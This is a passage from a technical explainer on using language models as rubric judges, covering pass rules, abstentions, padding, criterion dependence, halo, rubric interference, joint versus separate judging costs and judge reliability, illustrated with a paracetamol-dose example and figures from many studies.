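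One remedy is to score each answer in both directions and average the results. This brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it takes twice as many scoring runs, and some of the gain may come from having two scores instead of one. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether yes-or-no checks, which have no numbered levels, avoid the problem.

### When the judge cannot tell

A judge that hasn't seen the NHS guidance may be unable to check a dose, and if it must answer yes or no, it will guess. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore let the judge answer "cannot assess". The developer then chooses whether to leave the criterion out of the average, count it as zero, give partial credit or fail it.

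Leaving out a criterion the judge can't assess can raise the score. Suppose an answer scores 3 for completeness, 4 for safety and 5 for style, and the judge can't assess correctness. The mean of the three scores is 4.0. If a better-informed judge would have given correctness a 2, the mean of all four would be 3.5. A loop that leaves out such criteria rewards a writer for making a claim too vague to check.

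Some judges abstain much more than others. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that read both images and text, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL abstained on nearly half of one class of test cases, while LLaVA-Critic rarely abstained. Abstentions can also cluster on one criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that nearly all abstentions on a set of chatbot dialogues were on whether the chatbot recovered from errors. This is likely because many of the dialogues contained no error to recover from.

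A rubric should have separate options for "does not apply" and "cannot assess". The average can safely exclude a criterion that doesn't apply. If the judge can't assess correctness or safety because a source is missing, the answer shouldn't pass until someone supplies it.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Let sᵢ be the score on criterion i and wᵢ its weight. Four common pass rules start from these formulas:

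- Weighted mean: M = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
- Minimum: m = the lowest of s₁, …, sₙ
- Every check must pass: P = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, where cᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"
- Mean with a floor: F = M if correctness and safety both score at least f; otherwise the answer fails

The first two also need a pass mark, such as 3.5. Written weights are at least visible, whereas a judge that gives one overall score weighs the criteria in its own way.

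Suppose two new drafts tell the reader to leave three hours between doses instead of four. Both give the daily maximum and the warnings, and both omit the lower dose for people under 50 kg. The first is a rambling paragraph that ends with the dose, while the second gives the same information in short sentences, starting with the dose.

| | Draft one | Draft two |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 2 |
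| Completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Safety | 4 | 4 |
| Style | 2 | 5 |
| Mean, equal weights | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Mean, weights 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 |
| Mean with a floor of 4 | fails | fails |

Under equal weights, the increase in the style score alone raises the mean from 2.75 to 3.5. With a pass mark of 3.5, the loop would stop and deliver the wrong gap. Giving correctness four times the weight of style makes the increase in the mean smaller. The minimum score stays the same, and the floor fails both drafts because correctness is below 4.

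*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that a weighted mean can rank a less correct answer above a more correct one, whatever positive weights are chosen. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and correctness has weight w. Answer A scores 0 on correctness and 1 on everything else, so its mean is 1 − w. Answer B scores b on every criterion, so its mean is b. If b is more than 0 but less than 1 − w, B is more correct but A has the higher mean. For example, if w is 0.4, A gets 0.6 and beats an answer that scores 0.5 on every criterion. With a larger w, B loses only at lower values of b, but it can still lose. The mean remains useful for ranking answers that have already met the minimum score for correctness.

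*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how a weighted sum rewards padding. The research team edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

The team then grouped the same criteria without rewording them, so that a group earned points only if all its criteria held. Naming an item no longer helped (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. In a third version, the team rewrote the groups and gave each one a condition that cancels all its points, such as delaying urgent care. Deleting the advice now lowered the score by 2.2 points and recommending a needless, risky test lowered it by 5.8, although naming an item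 again raised it by 2.2. Grouping therefore reduces the gain from padding, but important omissions still lose few points unless the rubric explicitly penalizes them.

Existing benchmarks set their floors in different ways. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a program that would make the cutting tool collide with something scores zero, however closely the finished part matches the design. *PPT-Eval* (2026) describes a similar rule in another benchmark, Mind2Web 2, which gives zero if any critical item fails and otherwise averages the other items. PPT-Eval's own rule is softer, and failures on non-critical items can remove at most 0.3 of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives zero if any essential criterion scores below half, or if two are only partly met. Tolerating one partly met criterion makes sense because judges are often off by one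 level.

The minimum passing score should be tested on labelled answers. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet rate security reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities. Of the reports that missed a finding, 95.8% passed at a threshold of 3 and 58.3% at 4. None passed at 5, but only slightly more than half of the correct reports did. None of these thresholds worked well, because the levels had no task-specific definitions.

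### The price of strict rules

"Every check must pass" offers strong protection against compensation, but every check is another chance for the judge to reject a good answer. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of ten checks, and the errors are independent. Then the share of good answers that pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

No single check looks faulty, yet the rubric rejects four good answers in ten. Allowing one "no" helps considerably:

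| Number of checks | Every check must pass | One "no" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |

How many good answers fail depends on how the errors overlap. If the errors all fell on the same few answers, 95% of good answers would still pass. In the security task, treating the checks as independent was a good approximation. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the pass rates of the separate checks for each system, and the product came within two points of the observed rate across 12 versions of the rubric.

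They also changed the pass rule without changing any of the judge's answers. The model-written rubric had passed 5.6% of correct reports, and it passed 69.4% when they allowed one "no". Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the figure at 5.6%. Results on RAGTruth were similar, with ten checks passing 75% of faithful answers when written as a paragraph but only 41% as a list. In two runs with the list, the judge rejected 29 and 34 of the 80 faithful responses that it had accepted without any rubric, and it accepted none that it had previously rejected.

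A looser rule lets more bad answers through. Among the security reports, for example, the rubric that Opus had revised after seeing labelled reports caught all 72 flawed ones, but 24 of them failed only one check. If one "no" had been allowed, those 24 would have passed, and the share of flawed reports caught would have dropped from 100% to 67%.

Allowing any one "no" treats all checks alike, so a dose answer with the wrong daily maximum would pass if that were its only fault. It is safer to require the few checks on which harm depends, such as the daily maximum, and allow one "no" among the rest. With three required checks, seven others and a 5% error rate on each, about 86% of good answers pass the required checks and 96% pass the others, so 82% pass overall, compared with 60% if all ten checks were required.

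Like a bundled criterion, a strict pass rule hides progress, because a draft that fails six checks and a revision that fails one both get zero. The developer can use the strict rule to decide when to stop revising and the number of passed checks to compare drafts that failed.

### Criteria that depend on one another

The formulas so far treat each criterion as a separate source of credit. But in the dose example, clear presentation has little value if the gap is wrong, and may even make the mistake easier to follow. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A prerequisite is a criterion that must be met before another deserves full credit, as correctness is for presentation in the dose example. An activation condition limits a criterion to certain situations. For instance, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should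 count only if the answer gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a dependent criterion when its prerequisite fails. With scores between 0 and 1, the adjusted style score is

style × [correctness + (1 − correctness) × λ]

where λ is the share of credit that survives if correctness is 0. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.

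On this scale, both drafts score 0.25 for correctness, and their style scores are 0.25 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the adjusted style scores are 0.1 and 0.4. The plain mean rises from 0.44 to 0.63 between the drafts, while the adjusted mean rises only from 0.40 to 0.48. Draft two still gets credit for being easier to read, but much less than under the plain mean.

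Setting λ to 0 everywhere is stricter, but it did worse when Lv and colleagues used the scores to train models. On medical, writing and legal benchmarks, a Qwen model averaged 66.4 after training with a plain weighted sum, 64.0 with this hard rule and 72.6 with GEAR. Judge error is probably the reason, because one mistaken "no" on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 cases labelled by people, the hard rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. This is only weak evidence against a floor in a self-evaluation loop, because a mistaken "no" there usually leads to one more revision, whereas in training it teaches the model that a good answer was worthless.

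GEAR needs an accurate map of which criteria depend on which. With the links rewired at random, it did slightly worse on the medical benchmark than the plain sum (55.8 against 56.7). A simpler method is to write the condition into the dependent criterion and average as usual. Across two models, this raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2, over half of GEAR's improvement. For the dose question, "Does the dose come in the first sentence?" becomes "Does the first sentence give the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets?", and an answer that opens with the wrong dose no longer earns the point.

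## Getting a separate judgment on each criterion

Requiring a minimum correctness score excludes a well-written answer with the wrong dose only if the quality of the writing doesn't affect that score. A judge might form one overall impression of the answer and let it influence every score. Tidier sentences could then raise the correctness score from 3 to 4, and the draft would meet the minimum even though the dose was still wrong.

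In joint judging, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns every score in one reply, while in separate judging it gets one criterion per call. Joint judging needs fewer calls, but most of the evidence that judges blend their scores comes from joint judging.

### Style, correctness and the overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran an early test on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. A judge normally compares each model's answer with one by GPT-4 and states only which it prefers. The researchers had it first compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt told the judge not to mix the criteria and not to favour longer answers. They then calculated how closely each criterion tracked the overall score from one model to the next, averaged over four judges:

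| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than the prompt asks for. The style score may instead have reflected how much the judge liked the answer, which would fit the numbers equally well. The rubric described good style as varied and conversational, without needless lists or stock introductions, yet the top-scoring model, a small fine-tuned version of Llama, gave wordy, lecturing, blandly polite answers.

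The researchers also altered that model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

For the factual errors, they reversed one claim per answer. One edited answer, for example, advised making sure that some data was *not* in a consistent format. The comparison is a little uneven, because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence, while a reversed fact changes only one. Shortening also removed tips and code comments, so part of the 63% may reflect lost content. Still, reversing one fact, such as the daily maximum in the dose answer, could do more harm than any tone. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current judges may well be stricter about facts.

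### How much of the verdict the criterion scores explain

A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and the same five criteria. They introduced a measure called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. Let oᵢ be the overall verdict on comparison i, and fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ the five criterion scores. The researchers find the weights β that best fit

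oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

and calculate

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors εᵢ²) / (sum of the squared deviations of oᵢ from its mean)

They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way, and keep the higher R². R² ranges from 0, where the five scores don't help predict the verdict, to 1, where they predict it exactly.

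| Judge | Variation in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this comes from the study's setup. The researchers told the judges to consider, for each question, which criteria mattered most. A judge that did so would weight correctness heavily for a chemistry question and style heavily for a poem, and a single set of weights can't reproduce such verdicts. Unreadable replies also added noise, because the researchers recorded them as ties. DeepSeek-R1-32B gave unreadable scores in 8 to 40% of cases, depending on the setup, and GPT-4o-mini in 0.06%. The ranking of the judges therefore partly reflects how well they kept to the required format.

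A self-evaluation loop can avoid the problem by asking the model only for scores on each criterion and combining them with the developer's pass rule. The scores then fully explain the result. But this helps only if the scores carry separate information, and Feuer and colleagues found little sign of that. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the four judges was above 0.93. The researchers call this factor collapse, meaning that criteria with different definitions behave as if they were the same one.

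Such a high correlation doesn't prove that the judges confused the criteria. Strong models tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores on these criteria would be correlated.

### Why safety looked independent in the first study

The 2024 study had found an apparent exception. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. This method looks for a few hidden influences, or factors, that could account for the correlations among the scores. A criterion's loading shows how strongly it moves with a factor. Correctness, completeness and style had almost equal loadings on the first factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81), but safety had a loading of only 0.10. The sum of a criterion's squared loadings gives the share of its variation that the factors explain:

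0.097² + 0.179² + 0.020² ≈ 0.04

About 96% of the variation in safety scores was unrelated to the other criteria. In the second study, most criteria seemed to merge.

Neither study explains the difference, but averaging probably accounts for much of it. The factor analysis used single judgments, while the very high correlations seem to come from scores averaged over many questions. Most chatbot questions raise no safety issue, so the judge usually records a tie. A slight tendency to call the better-liked answer safer is hard to detect in any one comparison, but it becomes visible over hundreds of questions because the noise cancels out.

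A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose general quality varies across models with a standard deviation of 1, and each safety score is 0.1 times a model's quality plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between quality and the average of n safety scores is then

r = 0.1 / √(0.1² + 1/n)

This is 0.10 for a single judgment and 0.91 for the average of 500 judgments, although the judge behaves the same way in both cases. Similarly, in the first study, safety was almost unrelated to the other criteria in single judgments but correlated with the overall score at 0.727 when the researchers compared whole models.

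A loop judges one answer at a time, so the single judgments are the better guide to how it will behave. They give only limited evidence that each criterion is judged separately. A nearly independent safety score could come from a careful assessment of safety, but random scores would be just as independent. Scores for correctness, completeness and style moved together, although correctness also varied somewhat on its own, with a loading of 0.57 on a second factor.

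### Measuring halo with essay graders

To find out whether a judge blends its scores, researchers have to separate the correlation the judge adds between criteria from the correlation already present in the answers. Educational researchers have long studied this blending in human graders. They call it halo, meaning correlation among criterion scores beyond what the answers explain.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, applies their methods to language models. It mainly uses 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has five official competencies worth up to 200 points each. Another 1,400 essays come from ASAP, an English collection in which two trained people scored every essay. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data, then had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score every essay three times. One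 model did not score the English essays because its provider had withdrawn it.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the essays a judge scores higher than predicted for grammar also tend to score higher than predicted for argument, the judge's residuals for those two competencies correlate. The judge's halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

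The planned analysis compared judges on the Brazilian essays with humans on the English ones, and the judges seemed to show more halo. But the essays, the criteria and the language all differed. Sunkavalli therefore collected 7,700 more judgments, in which the models scored two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters. This reversed the result:

| Comparison | Halo of the judges | Halo of the human raters |
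|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, humans on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses although their scores hadn't changed, possibly because the second analysis estimated essay quality from the scores of eleven models and only two people. A person who disagreed with the models about an essay as a whole would have residuals in the same direction on every trait, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and adds that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way. The audit therefore gives no good reason to think that models blend their scores more than trained people do.

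One paper includes a direct test of separate judging. Six of the cheaper models scored Brazilian essays again, with one call per competency instead of one call for all five. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. The test was exploratory and used 3,750 calls, enough for six models to score five competencies on 125 essays. It suggests that about half of the halo came from producing the scores together. The other half remained even when the model couldn't see its other scores, so a model may form a general impression of an essay whichever competency it is asked to score.

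### When a verdict depends on its neighbours

Joint judging can also distort scores without making them more alike. Rubric interference occurs when the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes four tests for it, which change only what surrounds the criterion and keep the answer and the criterion itself the same. The last column applies each test to the check "Does the answer give the 24-hour maximum?"

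| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | The criterion appears alone, then in the full rubric | Alone, then with seven other checks |
| Subsetting | A small group of criteria grows into a larger one | With two other checks, then with seven |
| Reordering | The order of the criteria | First in the list, then last |
| Noise | Criteria from an unrelated conversation join the list | Next to a check about a sprained ankle |

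The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and a small Llama model on three datasets. In the expansion test on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts when judging the criteria together as when judging them separately in only 36% of conversations. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a judgment.

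A single changed verdict makes the whole conversation count as a mismatch, so the 36% figure makes agreement look worse than it is. On individual criteria, the joint and separate verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time. If changes occurred independently, all ten verdicts in a conversation would match with a probability of 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30, close to the observed 36%. The test set was also small, with only 50 of the 500 conversations. But a loop that requires every check to pass is just as sensitive to a single changed verdict.

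Interference was stronger on graded scales. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for only 20% of answers. Reordering the criteria left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for 26%.

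Scores can move apart when a model judges criteria jointly. Qwen3-14B rated an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged each criterion separately. In joint judging, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The model's explanation also changed, from describing the idea as accurate but lacking a citation to stating that the answer offered no factual evidence at all. A halo effect would have pulled the two scores together, so a developer who looks only for suspiciously similar scores would miss this kind of error.

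A revision loop can accidentally cause interference between checks. A developer might save tokens by removing each check from the prompt once the answer has passed it. The second draft is then judged against a shorter list, and the verdict on a remaining check may change even though the relevant sentence hasn't. Adding a check halfway through can have the same effect. The list and its order should therefore stay fixed until the loop ends.

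SARA trains the judge to ignore the neighbouring criteria. The model writes a joint evaluation, and a slowly updated copy of it reads the analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in the prompt. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's, which requires no human labels. On ResearchQA, the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B gave identical joint and separate scores rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B also improved on ResearchQA, but its share on HealthBench stayed at 36%. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

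SARA also assumes that the separate verdict is the better one. The researchers compared both kinds with the verdicts of GPT-4.1 on HealthBench:

| Judge | Separate verdicts, agreement with GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts, agreement with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the criteria together. GPT-4.1 is itself a model, so agreeing with it doesn't guarantee accuracy, and most of these gaps are small for such a short test. But the results don't support the idea that separate verdicts are generally more accurate. The paper also notes that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

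### The case for a single reading

The strongest evidence in favour of one call comes from RAND, an American research organization. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading open-ended work with a rubric:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- List of items: the judge answers yes or no to one item per call, and the program adds up the points.
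- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimization: software tunes the prompt on synthetic examples.

Five models graded four kinds of material that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. Error was the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. The single rubric had the lowest error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and material, including one tie.

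Decomposition did worse than the single rubric every time. It raised the error by 0.2 to 4.4 points on the essays and by 9 to 25 points on the harmful requests. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate judging, because a model wrote the subcriteria and an optimizer set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. The experts also gave each essay one overall grade, which favored a judge that did the same. For the harmful requests, three people each marked whether the chatbot did what the user asked, and splitting that question into nine subcriteria could hardly improve on asking it directly.

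The biology questions are a fairer test, because the experts had graded each answer against its own list of 1 to 22 items:

| Judge | Error with the whole rubric in one call | Error with one call per item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the one for Haiku probably isn't. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble tracking many criteria at once. But on the DNA-ordering records, using one call per item made all five models 2 to 5 points less accurate. The transcripts there can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the task was to decide how far an agent had got, which is hard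 to assess one item at a time.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found a similar limit with AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. They took an agent's report, or the record of its reasoning and searches, and planted one fault in a copy. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy. The researchers varied two things: whether the judge gave one overall score or several rubric scores, and whether it read the whole text or one part at a time. The table shows how often the judges succeeded:

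| Judge and material | Whole text, overall score | Whole text, rubric | In parts, overall score | In parts, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reports | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4, agent records | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, agent records | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
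| Qwen3-32B, agent records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |

On reports, the rubric helped every judge. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since ties counted as failures and an average of several scores ties less often than one overall score. On the long agent records, the rubric mostly made little difference, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's success from 34.3% to 21.4% when the model read the records in parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge has too much to do at once when it must follow a long record, tell similar criteria apart and set several scores. If they are right, that is a reason to give such a judge fewer criteria per call.

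Reading in parts raised the success rate throughout the table. It helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro find local faults, such as missing evidence, but reading the whole text worked better for faults that no single passage reveals, such as a report that drifts away from the question. Splitting the answer is therefore riskier than splitting the rubric. A judge that checks the dose answer for one criterion should see the entire answer, because a correct gap in the first sentence doesn't help if the last sentence contradicts it.

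### When to split, and what it costs

Judging each criterion in a separate call makes the most sense for criteria that bear on harm, for smaller judges, and for long lists of specific checks. A single call is better when a criterion concerns the work as a whole or when the goal is to predict one overall grade. A strong judge with a short list of clear checks may not need separate calls.

The number of calls is easy to work out. Eight checks on a first draft and three revisions take 4 calls jointly and 32 separately. The number of tokens depends on the length of the material. Let A be the tokens for the instructions, question, source and answer, c the tokens for one criterion, and n the number of criteria. The judge then reads

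- A + nc tokens per draft in joint judging
- n(A + c) tokens per draft in separate judging

With A = 800, c = 50 and n = 8, which might be typical for the dose question, judging the criteria together takes 1,200 tokens and judging them separately takes 6,800. For a research brief with 20,000 tokens of sources, the totals are 20,400 and 160,400.

Judging each criterion separately raises the cost less than these figures suggest. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three models judged the same answers both ways, with 1,021 requests for whole rubrics and 5,003 for single criteria. Separate judging took about three times as many input tokens but cost only about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One reason is that the judges' reasoning and explanations grew much less than the input. The DeepSeek figure is probably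 too low because the service handling the requests sent the two runs to different providers at different prices.

Separate calls also lose fewer verdicts when a request fails. A failed request for a single criterion loses only one verdict, while five of DeepSeek's whole-rubric requests failed and lost 24 in total.

A developer can judge some criteria separately and group the rest. For the dose question, the checks on the single dose, the daily maximum and other products with paracetamol could each have their own call, and the remaining five could share one. That makes 4 calls per draft and 16 for the whole loop, half as many as with full separation. The arrangement has to stay the same from draft to draft. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the scores changed a great deal. If a loop judged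 early drafts jointly and the last one separately, the score could rise because the method changed, even if the draft was no better.

To choose between judging all the criteria in one call and judging each in its own call, the developer can try both methods on about 50 answers and have a person decide the cases where the verdicts differ. If the separate verdict is usually right on a criterion in those cases, that criterion should be judged in its own call. If the two methods almost always agree, the extra calls add very little.

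## Measuring whether the judge can be trusted, and rechecking when it changes

A developer can use the same 50 answers to test the judge itself. The first test, which takes the least effort, is to have the judge score the answers several times and see whether its verdicts change. Other judges then score the answers, followed by people, and the developer compares their scores with the judge's on each criterion separately. If the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, calibration can correct part of the error. From then on, the developer rechecks the judge at fixed intervals and whenever the model behind it changes.

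Human raters come late in this order because they are expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid Rwandan clinicians about $9 per answer rated, while their most expensive model judge cost about 12 cents.

### Repeating the scoring

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers to each of 29 questions was better. The flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. At temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The test's design probably raised all these figures, because the paired answers were of similar quality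 and their order varied between runs, so a preference for whichever answer came first would have been counted as flips.

The two models also scored each answer by itself, as the judge in a loop does, on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85, so two equally good answers could easily differ by up to

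1.96 × 0.85 ≈ 1.7 points

With these judges, a rise from 8 to 9 after a revision is very weak evidence that the revision helped. Scoring each version four times and averaging the scores halves the margin of error to about 0.8 points.

Larger models tend to be steadier. When Williams and colleagues ran their judges three times on the same answers, the runs agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.90. (Weighted kappa counts a disagreement of three points as worse than a disagreement of one.)

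Caching can invalidate a repeat test by returning a stored copy of the earlier reply instead of a new one. In Anand (2026), *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmark noise, this initially happened with 99.8% of the repeated requests. The identifiers on the replies showed that they were copies. Without those identifiers, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are biased or wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they reran, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when it compared two answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its agreement with the correct labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.29.

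### Comparing judges with one another

A second judge can reveal a fault that repetition hides. Severity is a judge's tendency to score lower than a reference across all answers. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli measured it against the human scores on the Brazilian essays, which have a maximum of 1,000 points. The table shows six of the 12 judges:

| Judge | Average distance from the human score | Correlation with the human scores |
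|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge were 219 points apart, yet all 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation can't detect severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. On the English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

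If a loop stops at a fixed score, a harsher judge can make it run longer. An essay that Llama scores at 650 might get about 430 from Sonnet 4.6, so with a pass mark of 600, a loop using Llama as the judge would stop, while one using Sonnet 4.6 would keep revising the same text.

Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the scores by source:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
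| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and topic together | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge and essay together | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

"Judge and essay together" means that a judge likes or dislikes a particular essay more than its general severity would predict. From these figures it is possible to calculate the reliability of an absolute score, meaning a score that someone compares with a fixed pass mark. The audit doesn't report this calculation. It counts the variation between essays and topics, 836 + 13,716 = 14,552, as signal and everything else as error. With j judges and r runs of each,

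reliability = 14,552 / [14,552 + (4,048 + 245 + 3,471)/j + 1,877/(j × r)]

| Design | Calls per essay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three runs | 3 | 0.63 |
| Three judges, one run each | 3 | 0.82 |

Even with unlimited runs, one judge reaches a reliability of only 0.65, because repeating runs averages out only the variance in the last row of the variance table. Using several different judges also averages out their differences in severity and taste.

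The 0.82 result measures agreement, and the judges could agree on wrong scores. On average, the 12 judges scored 88 points below the human graders, but the formula has no term for an error that all judges share. If every judge overrated essays with long words, the formula would count this as real variation between essays. Accuracy was poor. The best judge's error was smaller than the gap between two trained people on only one of the four English essay sets.

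Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that majority voting helps little when errors are shared. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers, a small Qwen model chose correctly 46.3% of the time in one run and 48.2% by majority vote over five runs. Across the Qwen models, errors in repeated runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

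### Why more questions don't replace a second judge

Suppose the developer compares average scores over many questions to see whether the loop beats a single draft. A judge's constant severity cancels out, since the same judge scores both versions. But if the judge is biased toward the style of the revised answers, that bias raises their scores on every question, so adding questions won't average it out.

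Anand measured the effect with 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt, and scores from 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can't exceed

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring particular systems)

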